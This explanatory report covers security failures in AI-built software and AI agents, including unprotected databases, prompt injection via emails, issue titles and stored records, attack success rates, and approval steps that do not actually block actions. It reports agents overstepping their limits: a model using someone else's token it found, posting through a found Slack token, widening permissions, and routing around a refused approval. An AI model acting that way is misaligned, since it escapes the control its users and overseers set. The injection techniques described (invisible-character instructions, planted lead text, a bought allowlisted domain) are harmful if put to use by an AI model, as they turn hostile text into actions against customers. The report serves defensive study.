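The agents in these deletions used credentials that were supposed to be secret or restricted. Some applications built with AI lacked rules about who could read or change which records, so visitors didn't need a secret credential.

Many such applications store their data with Supabase, a database service. Code in the visitor's browser sends requests directly to the database, using a key that anyone can see. This is safe if the database has row-level security, rules that set which rows of a table each person may read or change. For the kettle shop, one rule might let customers read only their own orders. Without row-level security, anyone with the public key can access the whole table. The application still works, so a builder who tests it with a single account has no reason to suspect a problem.

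Lovable is a platform that generates web applications from users' descriptions. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Matt Palmer found he could read the whole user table of Linkable, a site built with Lovable, including about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then scanned the projects in Lovable's public showcase and found 303 endpoints without adequate access rules in 170 of the 1,645 projects (10.3%). The exposed information included phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

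Palmer worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, so he had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw. But an engineer at Palantir found it independently, and posted publicly in April 2025 about extracting people's debts and home addresses. The scan may have missed some cases, because it covered only home pages and didn't involve logging in. A showcase also isn't a random sample, so 10.3% isn't necessarily the rate for all Lovable projects.

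In May, Palmer checked Linkable again. The site now had rules for logged-in users but not for anonymous requests, and he added a record that marked him as having paid. Linkable charged only $2, but a visitor with the same access to the kettle shop's database could mark any order as paid. The flaw was in deployed generated code, and the new record changed data in a live system. Palmer added it as a demonstration and reports no theft or fraud.

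Lovable had added a security scanner in April, but Palmer says it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. A rule that let everyone read every order would have passed. Palmer's formal notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes the flaw as default rules that could fail to match an application's business logic. The fix is to write rules for what each kind of user may do and test them from a second account and with no account.

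The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's entry for the flaw, marks it as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may settle who is liable, but many people choose such a platform because they can't program, and it doesn't help customers who have never heard of row-level security.

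Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same gap. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all the code. In January 2026, the security company Wiz found the public key within minutes of browsing the site and could use it to read and change the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 4.75 million exposed records, including 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Fortune (2026) stresses that anyone on the internet had this access, not just logged-in users.

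Far fewer people were affected than the 1.5 million tokens might suggest, since about 17,000 people owned all the agents. But the exposure extended beyond Moltbook because some private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts. One missing set of rules on a social network could therefore have let strangers use accounts on an unrelated service.

Moltbook closed the gaps in under three hours, but needed four rounds of fixes. The first round protected the tables that held tokens and email addresses. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts, and changed one to prove it. After Moltbook blocked editing, Wiz found more exposed tables. Write access was especially risky because thousands of agents read the site's posts, and an attacker could have planted hostile text for them. Wiz reported no malicious use and says it has deleted the data it accessed.

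### Are these just ordinary permission errors?

Amazon defends Kiro by arguing that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual change, and this argument could apply to every case here. Programmers left out access checks and issued over-powerful keys long before language models existed. The National Vulnerability Database classes the Lovable flaw as incorrect authorisation, which is not specific to AI. The repairs were also conventional, such as Railway's delay before deletion, Replit's separate databases and Moltbook's access rules.

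Amazon is right that these are old errors with old fixes. But excess permissions do harm only when someone or something uses them, and agents are more likely to do so than most of the programs and people that had them before. A conventional script with Crane's token would have kept adding and removing domains, and an employee would probably have asked a colleague about the mismatch. An agent that meets an obstacle may instead look for a way around it and try whatever credentials it finds.

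An agent can go beyond the access it was given, and Anthropic had seen Claude Opus 4.6 do so before the PocketOS deletion. The model's system card, a report on its testing published in February 2026, describes a case in which an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but it was not logged in. The model searched an internal system, found a token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another case, it used a Slack token it had found to post a question in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic also ran an automated monitor on about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work and found occasional similar cases, including some in which the model chose overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed.

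Anthropic gives no rate for these incidents, but in its simulated coding tasks, some of which involved deleting data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than the model before it. Still, better average behavior guarantees little when one request can delete everything, as the case of Crane's database shows.

The Financial Times report also raises a problem for Amazon's argument. According to The Decoder, the engineers who used Kiro did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require for such changes. If that is true, a check that covered engineers' own work did not cover an agent acting for them, and the same change made by hand might have been stopped. The Decoder also says it is awkward for Amazon that the company introduced mandatory peer review only after the incident. That is weaker evidence, because a sensible company would add peer review after any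 permission error.

Abdelwahab also argues that a person who types a delete command knows why, whereas an agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift. He adds that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. He works for Railway, whose API deleted the data without requiring confirmation, so he has some reason to emphasise the agent's part. But agents did make Railway's old design more dangerous, because the API had always carried out authenticated requests immediately, on the assumption that whoever wrote the program had meant the deletion.

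Better models have not yet removed the problem. In its system card for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. The agencies recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access and use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. That would rule out using agents for a refund process that handles customers' addresses and payments.

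With Lovable, AI mainly increased the number of people who can publish an application and the number of times one omission can recur. A programmer who forgets an access rule exposes one project, but a platform with unsafe defaults can expose every project whose owner doesn't know to change them. Shared defaults also make the flaw easier to prevent, because strict ones would protect new projects even if their owners had never heard of row-level security.

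## How does text in a ticket, document or API response become an action?

Outside text becomes an action when software carries it out instead of just reading it. This can happen through code injection, where a program runs the text as part of a command, or through prompt injection, where a model follows it as an instruction.

The kettle shop's refund process is vulnerable to both, because ordinary code processes each ticket's fields and the agent reads the message.

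### Code injection and the name O'Brien

Suppose a model wrote a function that finds a customer's orders by surname. The function builds a database command by joining the start of the command, an opening quotation mark, the surname and a closing quotation mark. This works for Smith. With O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, tries to read the rest of the name as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by entering text that the database will run as a command.

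Stripping out dangerous characters is unreliable because the programmer has to think of all of them, and some, like the apostrophe in O'Brien, belong in real names. A parameterised query avoids both problems. The function sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database interprets the command without using the surname. Nothing in the slot can then change the command, and the database only compares the slot's contents with the names on file.

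This fix took years to become normal practice. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. He worries that companies are repeating the pattern by building generative AI into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection.

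### Why a model has no empty slot

A model processes instructions and data together, so it can't determine what a command does before processing the data, as a database can.

Most model providers let developers send their own instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls as separate, labelled messages. This resembles a parameterised query, but the labels end up in the same sequence of tokens as everything else. Because of their training, models usually give some labels more weight than others, but nothing forces them to.

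David C describes three approaches that researchers are trying: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize their instructions over text in the data that resembles instructions, and marking which parts of the input are data. None is a complete fix, but they can help. He cites work by Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder. He is most wary of filters that block known hostile phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request, and of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

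| | Code injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What misreads the text | A database, command line or similar program | A language model |
| Where the weakness is | In particular lines of code | In how the model handles all text |
| What the attacker writes | Valid commands in the right computer language | Ordinary language, in any wording that works |
| Does the same text work every time? | Usually, until someone repairs the code | Often not |
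| Firm fix | Pass data separately from commands | None inside the model |

The two can also combine when a planted message leads the agent to pass on a malicious order reference, which faulty code then inserts into a command.

David C advises workflow designers to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. The worst outcome is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the kettle shop, that is whatever a stranger could do with the refund key. Any firm boundary has to be enforced outside the model, for example by separating the part of the system that reads tickets from the part that acts on them. If the shop can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

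### Snowflake and Copilot Autofix, June 2026

Snowflake, a cloud data company, develops some of its software in public on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. In one of these projects, each new issue triggered an automated workflow that prepared the issue's title for Jira, the tracker that Snowflake's staff use internally. The workflow therefore had access to a Jira credential.

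*Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes how the workflow became vulnerable. At first, the workflow stored each title in a variable, a named slot that the script could read, and a separate tool placed the contents into the message for Jira. This was safe because the title never became part of the script. On 18 June 2026, a commit co-authored by Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that uses AI to suggest code repairs, changed the workflow to paste the title straight into a command. The new version included a step to neutralise quotation marks, but GitHub inserted the title before that step ran, so the step could not protect the command.

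The workflow also had a condition that seemed to restrict who could trigger it. It looked up the author of a pull request and allowed the workflow to run unless that author was one particular bot. Opening an issue doesn't involve a pull request, so the author was always blank and the condition was always true. Even a working check would have blocked only that bot and let any person through, though Nagli presents it as a security gate that had been left open.

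Nagli works for Wiz, the security company that examined Moltbook. Wiz's Red Agent, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found the flaw while scanning Snowflake's public projects under the company's disclosure programme. Wiz then opened an issue with a command in its title. The workflow ran the command and sent the Jira credential to the researchers. The credential let them read projects on engineering, security compliance and bug bounties (rewards for reporting vulnerabilities). A workflow that forwards issue titles probably didn't need access to those projects.

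Wiz reported the flaw on 23 June, five days after the commit. Snowflake fixed it the same day by restoring the old pattern, and replaced the credential. Wiz had taken a real credential from a live system, but only to demonstrate the flaw, and says it has deleted the data. According to Snowflake's audit logs, nobody else used the flaw during the five days, and there is no evidence of harm.

Wiz sells security tools, so a story about its AI finding a vulnerability that another company's AI created is good advertising. But the commit and the fix are public, so anyone can check the main facts. It is less certain how much of the mistake was the model's, because the co-author label doesn't show which lines the model wrote, and somebody at Snowflake presumably accepted the change.

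The flaw was in deployed generated code. The new lines caused an ordinary script to run the title, so no model had to misread anything during the attack. The commit is also unusual because it removed an existing protection. In the flaw-copying experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents wrote safer code when similar code nearby contained the right safeguard, but the commit to Snowflake's workflow replaced the very lines that contained the safeguard.

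### Invoices with a message for the agent

In October 2026, financial controllers at several companies received fraudulent invoices containing hidden text meant for any AI agent reading their email. Sublime Security, which sells protection against such messages, reported the campaign on 26 October, according to its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. Trent (2026) summarises the findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

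The visible part of each email was a familiar fraud. The message appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and included a fake invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity firm. It offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, and an invented chain of earlier replies made the request look like part of an existing conversation.

The attacker wrote the hidden part in characters that email programs don't display. Microsoft (2026) explains that these characters were originally for tagging text by language and are now largely obsolete. Most fonts show nothing in their place, but a language model that receives the raw message can still read them. The agent could therefore read text in the email that the controller couldn't see.

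The hidden text contained an instruction for the agent to forward the email and its attachment to an address at the recipient's company that looked like accounts payable. It contained no request for payment. Forwarding an invoice is a routine job for an email agent, and an invoice from the controller's own mailbox looks more trustworthy than one from a stranger. If the agent ignored the hidden text, the controller might still fall for the visible request.

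The attack is not known to have succeeded. Trent mentions no agent that forwarded the email and no company that paid. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. Repeating the text in a summary is a wrong output, whereas forwarding the invoice would have been an execution-level failure. The message came from a real attacker, but the harm remains hypothetical, and the attack didn't depend on a flaw in AI-generated code.

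Attacks like this seem to be new. Scholten and Filar (2026) say in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, a Sublime post from June, that almost all the prompt injections they had been seeing tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that by October the security company Barracuda had also found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Both companies benefit if customers worry about such emails, and neither reports how often the attacks succeed. In a campaign that Microsoft described in September, invisible characters helped phishing emails get past ordinary filters, so finding such characters in an email doesn't prove that it was meant to attack an agent.

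These reports define "indirect" injection differently. Sublime Security calls an injection "direct" if it is meant to make an agent act and "indirect" if it is meant to mislead a security tool. David C uses "indirect" for any case in which someone without access to the system writes text that the system later processes, which covers both of Sublime Security's categories.

### Hostile text from the company's own systems

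A company can recognise an email from a stranger as outside material, but this becomes harder once it has stored the stranger's words in its own records.

In 2025, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated a flaw they named ForcedLeak in Agentforce, the agent in Salesforce's sales management software. They entered hostile instructions in a public web form that potential customers use to ask a company to contact them, and Salesforce stored the text as part of an ordinary sales lead. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent read the planted text with the rest of the record. It then collected other customer data and sent it to an outside address.

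Salesforce had a list of web addresses that the agent's output was allowed to reach, but one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce recovered the domain and, in September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. This fix doesn't rely on the model recognising hostile text, because even an agent that followed a planted instruction would have nowhere to send the data. The researchers reported no theft by anyone else. The weakness was in how the agent handled records, and there was no sign that AI-generated code caused it.

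Payment records can carry hostile text too. Blue41, a security company, tested a financial assistant for an unnamed European bank and found that a one-cent transfer could make it deliver a convincing, personalised phishing message to a customer. The assistant connects customers to the bank's back-end data, so the hostile text presumably reached it in a response from the bank's own systems. Those systems could have been working correctly, since an accurate record of a genuine payment can include text written by a stranger.

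Blue41 found this in a test. A phishing message on a screen is only a wrong output, and the customer would have to act on it before any money moved. An agent with permission to make transfers could have moved the money without the customer doing anything.

The kettle shop has the same problem with the courier's tracking status. If a driver can add a free-text note about a delivery, an agent that requests the status will read that note too.

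*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers many situations of this kind, including one in which an employee asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls its email tool, and the response includes a fake marketing email with planted text. In a successful attack, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and presents the rest as usual. The tool log would show what happened, but the employee has no reason to open it.

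### How often does prompt injection succeed?

That email test was one of 41 scenarios in a public contest that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For three weeks, 464 people tried to make 13 models take harmful actions by planting text in emails, files, web pages and tool results. The other published figures that include the number of attempts come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reports them.

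| Source | What was under attack | Attempts allowed | Added safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models in varied tasks | Rate for each attempt | None described | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
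| VentureBeat | Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |

In the contest, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call tools, which are the closest match to a refund process. The rate was 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

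Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because the contest favored attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they had to cause, while a stranger writing to the kettle shop would know neither. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool.

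But the headline rates understate how often the agents took a harmful action, because in most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid the action from the user. A wrongful refund is an execution-level failure for the shop even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

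The Opus 4.6 results are a reason not to give any model a single attack success rate. Every attack failed in one setting, but in another, attacks eventually succeeded in most cases. Added safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. A refund agent that calls a few tools doesn't closely resemble either setting, so a company would have to test its own process.

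All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones aren't automatically safer. In the contest, attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Some model families have improved. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injection, and mentions comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, improved again.

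Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says the contest's scenarios cover unintended financial transactions, data theft and data destruction. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week challenge against the agent software that companies use in production. Its results should indicate the risk to a working business better than a simulated conversation can.

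### What half a percent means for a busy shop

Even a 0.5% success rate per attempt can lead to successful attacks when a support desk receives many attempts. Suppose the kettle shop gets 1,000 tickets a day and one in every thousand is hostile, which makes 365 hostile tickets a year. If each has a 0.5% chance of working, the shop should expect about 1.8 successful attacks a year (365 × 0.005). At the contest's average for tool calls, 4.82%, it should expect nearly 18.

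At the lower rate, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or about 84%. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, so one hostile ticket's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. The expected number of successes, 1.8, doesn't depend on that assumption.

Real attempts are not independent. If each attempt on the screen-operating Opus 4.6 agent had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts, but they needed 200. Some situations are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so extra attempts achieve little once attackers have succeeded in the easy ones. Claude Opus 4.5's results in the contest were similarly uneven, with attackers finding at least one successful attack in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

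The shop's risk could be far below 84% if its process is hard to attack. If the process is easy to attack, successful attacks will probably cluster, because an attacker can resend text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

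A model can be riskier than a clerk who falls for fraudulent messages equally often, because an attacker can rehearse on the model but not on the clerk. Someone who knows or guesses which model a company uses can test different wordings on a private copy of the setup, where the company will never see the failures, and then send the best one to every business that relies on the same model. Companies let people pay invoices even though the average clerk may approve more than one fake refund in every 200, but that doesn't show that a model with a 1-in-200 error rate is equally safe.

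Attackers who have to practise on the live system are easier to catch. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating failed ones, since they may come from someone still refining an attack. Wiz's Red Agent failed with an error on its first attempt at Snowflake's workflow. But it corrected the mistake and obtained the credential soon afterwards, so an alert that someone read the next morning would have come too late.

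## Do approval steps in AI-generated workflows hold back the action?

Approval steps do not always hold back the action. In a March 2026 experiment, a coding agent built the same business workflow twice. Both versions requested approval for sensitive actions and then carried them out without waiting for an answer.

An approval gate blocks the action until an authorised person approves it, whereas an approval record only shows that somebody asked. The two can look the same on a screen because both produce a request with a number, a time and a status, but with only a record, the action can go ahead while the status is still "pending". In the kettle shop, a record alone would let a new employee into the customer database while her manager was still deciding whether she should have access.

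### Two builds from one specification

In *The Insecure Agent Workflow Layer*, the blogger joe-b-security gave a coding agent, GPT-5.4 running in the code editor Windsurf, a specification for software to help a customer operations team. The software had to work with a realistic internal application that already held tickets, incidents, customer accounts, documents, approvals and an audit log. The specification covered sorting tickets, announcing incidents, granting access and answering customers. It called for approvals on public announcements and access grants, and the coding agent chose the software's design.

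It built one version with CrewAI and one with LangGraph, two frameworks that supply ready-made parts for connecting models, tools and steps. Both versions produced useful ticket summaries and reasonable emails, created approval requests and wrote to the audit log.

On 12 March 2026, the LangGraph version prepared an incident update for a public status channel:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:41:25 | The workflow creates an approval request with the status "pending" |
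| 19:41:29 | The workflow posts the message to the public channel |
| Afterwards | The approval request is still pending |

Nobody had approved the message, and a refusal would not have stopped it, because the code requested approval and posted the message in the same step without checking for an answer.

The CrewAI version handled incident updates the same way but did worse with access. When it had to give a user access, it found a pending approval request, created another one, and then granted the access without waiting for a decision on either.

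The coding agent wrote the faulty code, and no attacker took part in these runs. The runs used a test application with invented data, so they harmed no one. In a live business, both the public message and the access grant would have been execution-level failures. An auditor might have missed them because the log contained the expected approval numbers.

### One word changed the destination and the label

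In the LangGraph version, a short function chose where to send each message by searching the request for words such as "public" or "executive". If it found neither, it chose an internal channel. joe-b-security tested this with three requests about one incident, asking for an update to the appropriate channel, a public update and an executive summary. The incident's record was labelled "restricted" throughout, but the message's destination, sensitivity label and approval behaviour changed with the wording of the request.

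The label changed because the code based it on the destination. The code labelled messages to the public channel "public" and all others "internal", even emails to customers outside the company. Nobody could tell from the label that restricted information was about to leave. To be useful, the label would have to come from the original record and stay with the information, so that the software could refuse an unsuitable destination.

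The wording of a request could therefore affect whether anyone had to review the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a system's designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. A designer could have made that decision once for restricted incidents, regardless of how an employee phrased the request.

### Redacted records that nobody requested

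The application could supply records with the sensitive fields removed, but both versions requested the full record every time and passed it to the model. These records included account notes that contained private phone numbers and a placeholder for a live secret key.

The CrewAI version copied the key into an incident summary and posted it to an internal channel. The LangGraph version had the same note when it drafted an email to a customer, but its model left the key out. Nothing in the code ensured this, and the model could have included the key in another run. Requesting the redacted view for customer emails would have ruled out a leak in the email, because the model would not have received the key.

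The application also stored trust labels, which marked text from outside the company as "imported". The generated workflows gave the model this text alongside the company's own notes and did not treat it differently. In one run of the CrewAI version, an imported comment influenced the wording of an email, which the workflow sent to a customer without requesting approval.

In a further test, joe-b-security replaced the generated keyword function with a model that read the incident and related documents, then chose the destination. After several other planted texts failed, the blogger planted a fake company rule about incident updates, which caused the model to send a neutral status update to the public channel instead of the internal one.

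This result comes from the experimenter's new routing step, not from a flaw that the coding agent wrote. The original function never read documents, so a planted document could not have changed its choice. The new step also removed the document's trust label before the model saw the text. The experimenter made the change because production systems increasingly let models choose destinations, so the test is relevant to those systems but not to the quality of the generated routing.

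The coding agent was still responsible for the missing gate. In the planted-document run, the workflow requested approval at 15:49:09 and published the message at 15:49:13, again while the request was pending. A working gate would have held the message until a person had seen where it was going, although it would not have stopped the model from choosing the wrong channel.

### How much of the fault lies in the specification?

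According to the specification, access grants "should support an approval path". A program that creates approval requests arguably meets this requirement, even if it grants access before anyone answers them. An experienced developer would probably have made access wait anyway, or asked what should happen after a refusal. But a company that gives this sentence to a coding agent has left open the important question of whether access depends on approval.

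The wording was stronger for public announcements, which "require destination-aware review". A review that nobody has completed seems unlikely to meet that requirement, so the coding agent deserves more blame for the public message than for the access grant.

The underlying application, which the coding agent did not write, was also at fault. It stored the approvals, so it could have looked up the pending request before granting access, but it accepted the workflow's instruction without checking.

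A better specification would require the application to reject an access grant unless an authorised person has approved that exact grant. A simple test is to leave a request pending and confirm that no access exists. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly wants government teams to build safeguards into an agent's decision logic so that the agent cannot bypass approvals.

One person ran the experiment, with one model and two builds, so it can't show how often coding agents make this mistake. The builds are not independent evidence, because a vague sentence in their shared specification could have misled the agent both times. The experiment had no human-built version for comparison, and it used GPT-5.4, which is several releases behind OpenAI's current models. Still, the two builds show that a workflow can look finished and have a full set of approval records even though the approvals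 don't control the action.

The coding agent had a better option, at least in LangGraph. An older documentation page from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, already described a function that saves the workflow's state and waits indefinitely for a person. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes a similar feature for version 1.8.0 and later.

When a workflow resumes after a pause, LangGraph reruns the whole step from the beginning, so LangChain advises developers to put actions after the pause. If the generated code had posted its message before pausing, it would have published the message once before asking for approval and again after the reply.

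In CrewAI, a model can map the reviewer's typed reply to an outcome such as "approved" or "rejected". Developers can set a default outcome for when the reviewer presses Enter without typing anything. CrewAI recommends a safe default, but one example on the same page uses "approved", so an empty reply would publish the content. For an access grant, separate approve and reject buttons would leave less room for misunderstanding.

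### What a working gate checks

A pause inside the workflow protects only that route. Another program with the same credential, or a faulty step elsewhere in the workflow, could still send the request. The final check therefore belongs in the system that carries out the action, which for an access grant is the application that controls access:

```
grant_access(request, approval_id):
    in one indivisible step:
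        approval = find_and_lock(approval_id)

        refuse if approval does not exist
        refuse if approval.status is not "granted"
        refuse if current_time is past approval.expires_at
        refuse if approval.approver is request.requester
        refuse if approval.approver may not approve this action
        refuse if approval.action is not exactly request.action

        mark approval as "used"
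        create the access grant
```

The requester is the person the agent is working for, and the application should identify that person from a login, not from anything the agent writes. The action includes every detail that matters, such as who receives access, to which records, at what level and for how long.

This gate would have stopped the access grant in the experiment at the second check, because the approval was pending. Comparing actions also prevents an agent from using someone's approval for read access to one account to request control of all of them. *ZeroGate* (2026) starts from this distinction between permission to use a tool and permission to make a particular request with it. Each approval is a short-lived pass that covers one exact action and works once. For a public announcement, the exact action would include the text, so changing the text would require a new approval.

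The indivisible step matters because a manager might withdraw her approval between the check and the action, or two copies of a request might both use the same approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking authority when the action takes effect, and includes computer-checked proofs that each approval works only once. In one set of its tests, the protected system refused agents whose approval had been silently withdrawn. In eleven of twelve cases, the agent then continued its work by publishing to a staging area for which it had separate authorisation.

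Agents often look for another way after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also points out. Every route to the same result therefore needs the same check. The approval step achieves nothing if the shop's agent can't grant access directly but can add the employee to a group that already has access, or if the agent's credential lets it change an approval from "pending" to "granted".

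*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that saves the agent's complete request, asks for approval, and lets the agent continue with other tasks while it waits. After approval, the system runs the saved request unchanged instead of asking the model to write it again. The request may no longer be suitable after a long wait, so LangChain recommends rechecking facts such as prices, stock and policy before acting.

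### Separation of duties

The gate rejects an approval from the person who made the request. This is separation of duties, the principle that nobody should have enough privileges to misuse a system on their own. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example of a paycheck, which one person should prepare and another should authorise.

An organisation can enforce the principle by defining roles that one person may not hold together. It can also use a two-person rule, which lets any authorised person take the first step and any other authorised person take the second. The pseudocode uses the two-person rule, so two managers can approve each other's requests but not their own.

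Giving agents different job titles does not separate their duties. The CrewAI version had agents for support, communications, operations and policy review, but they worked through a shared connection to the application. The same workflow code requested the approval and granted the access, so one program had enough authority to complete the whole process.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend real boundaries between roles, for example between an agent that reads information and one that acts on it. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. A second agent may catch an accidental mistake, but it is a weaker defence against text planted by an attacker, because the same text can mislead both agents. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

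When an agent asks its own user for permission, there is also no separation of duties. The user may catch a misunderstanding by the agent, but if she wants access she shouldn't have, she can approve the request herself.

### What happens when people receive many requests?

An approval step makes an action wait for a person, but that person may approve it without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

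Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which the agent regularly asked for permission. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

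The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Many may not have understood the command, or may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default. It reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands.

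Anthropic found that people approved 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request. Plans may be easier to judge than single commands, but people may also reject them because they want something done differently.

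People without a software background did better in a smaller experiment, but still approved many actions they hadn't asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks.

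| How people gave permission | Average requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| They set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fewer requests did not lead to better protection in this study. People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions later, and they usually approved. Nobody received more than 18 requests, so the study provides little evidence about people who receive hundreds. It also used a broad definition of excessive action, which included calling the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers might welcome that call, and 88% of the people who decided on every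 action allowed it, but 35% also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

There is some evidence that reviewers' behavior also changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents on GitHub. The share of changes they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first and last reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

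Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could mean a longer queue or more careful reading. The reviewers were checking code that could still change before release, which differs from approving an action that happens immediately.

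Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The number of approvals may therefore reflect how busy a company's staff are rather than how much they trust its agent.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not give enough information, typically because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to run a script may look routine even when the script deletes a folder.

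Companies can reduce the number of approval requests while keeping control of the important ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. This depends on a correctly configured sandbox, and it can't cover actions that have to take effect outside the sandbox, such as granting access or sending a public message.

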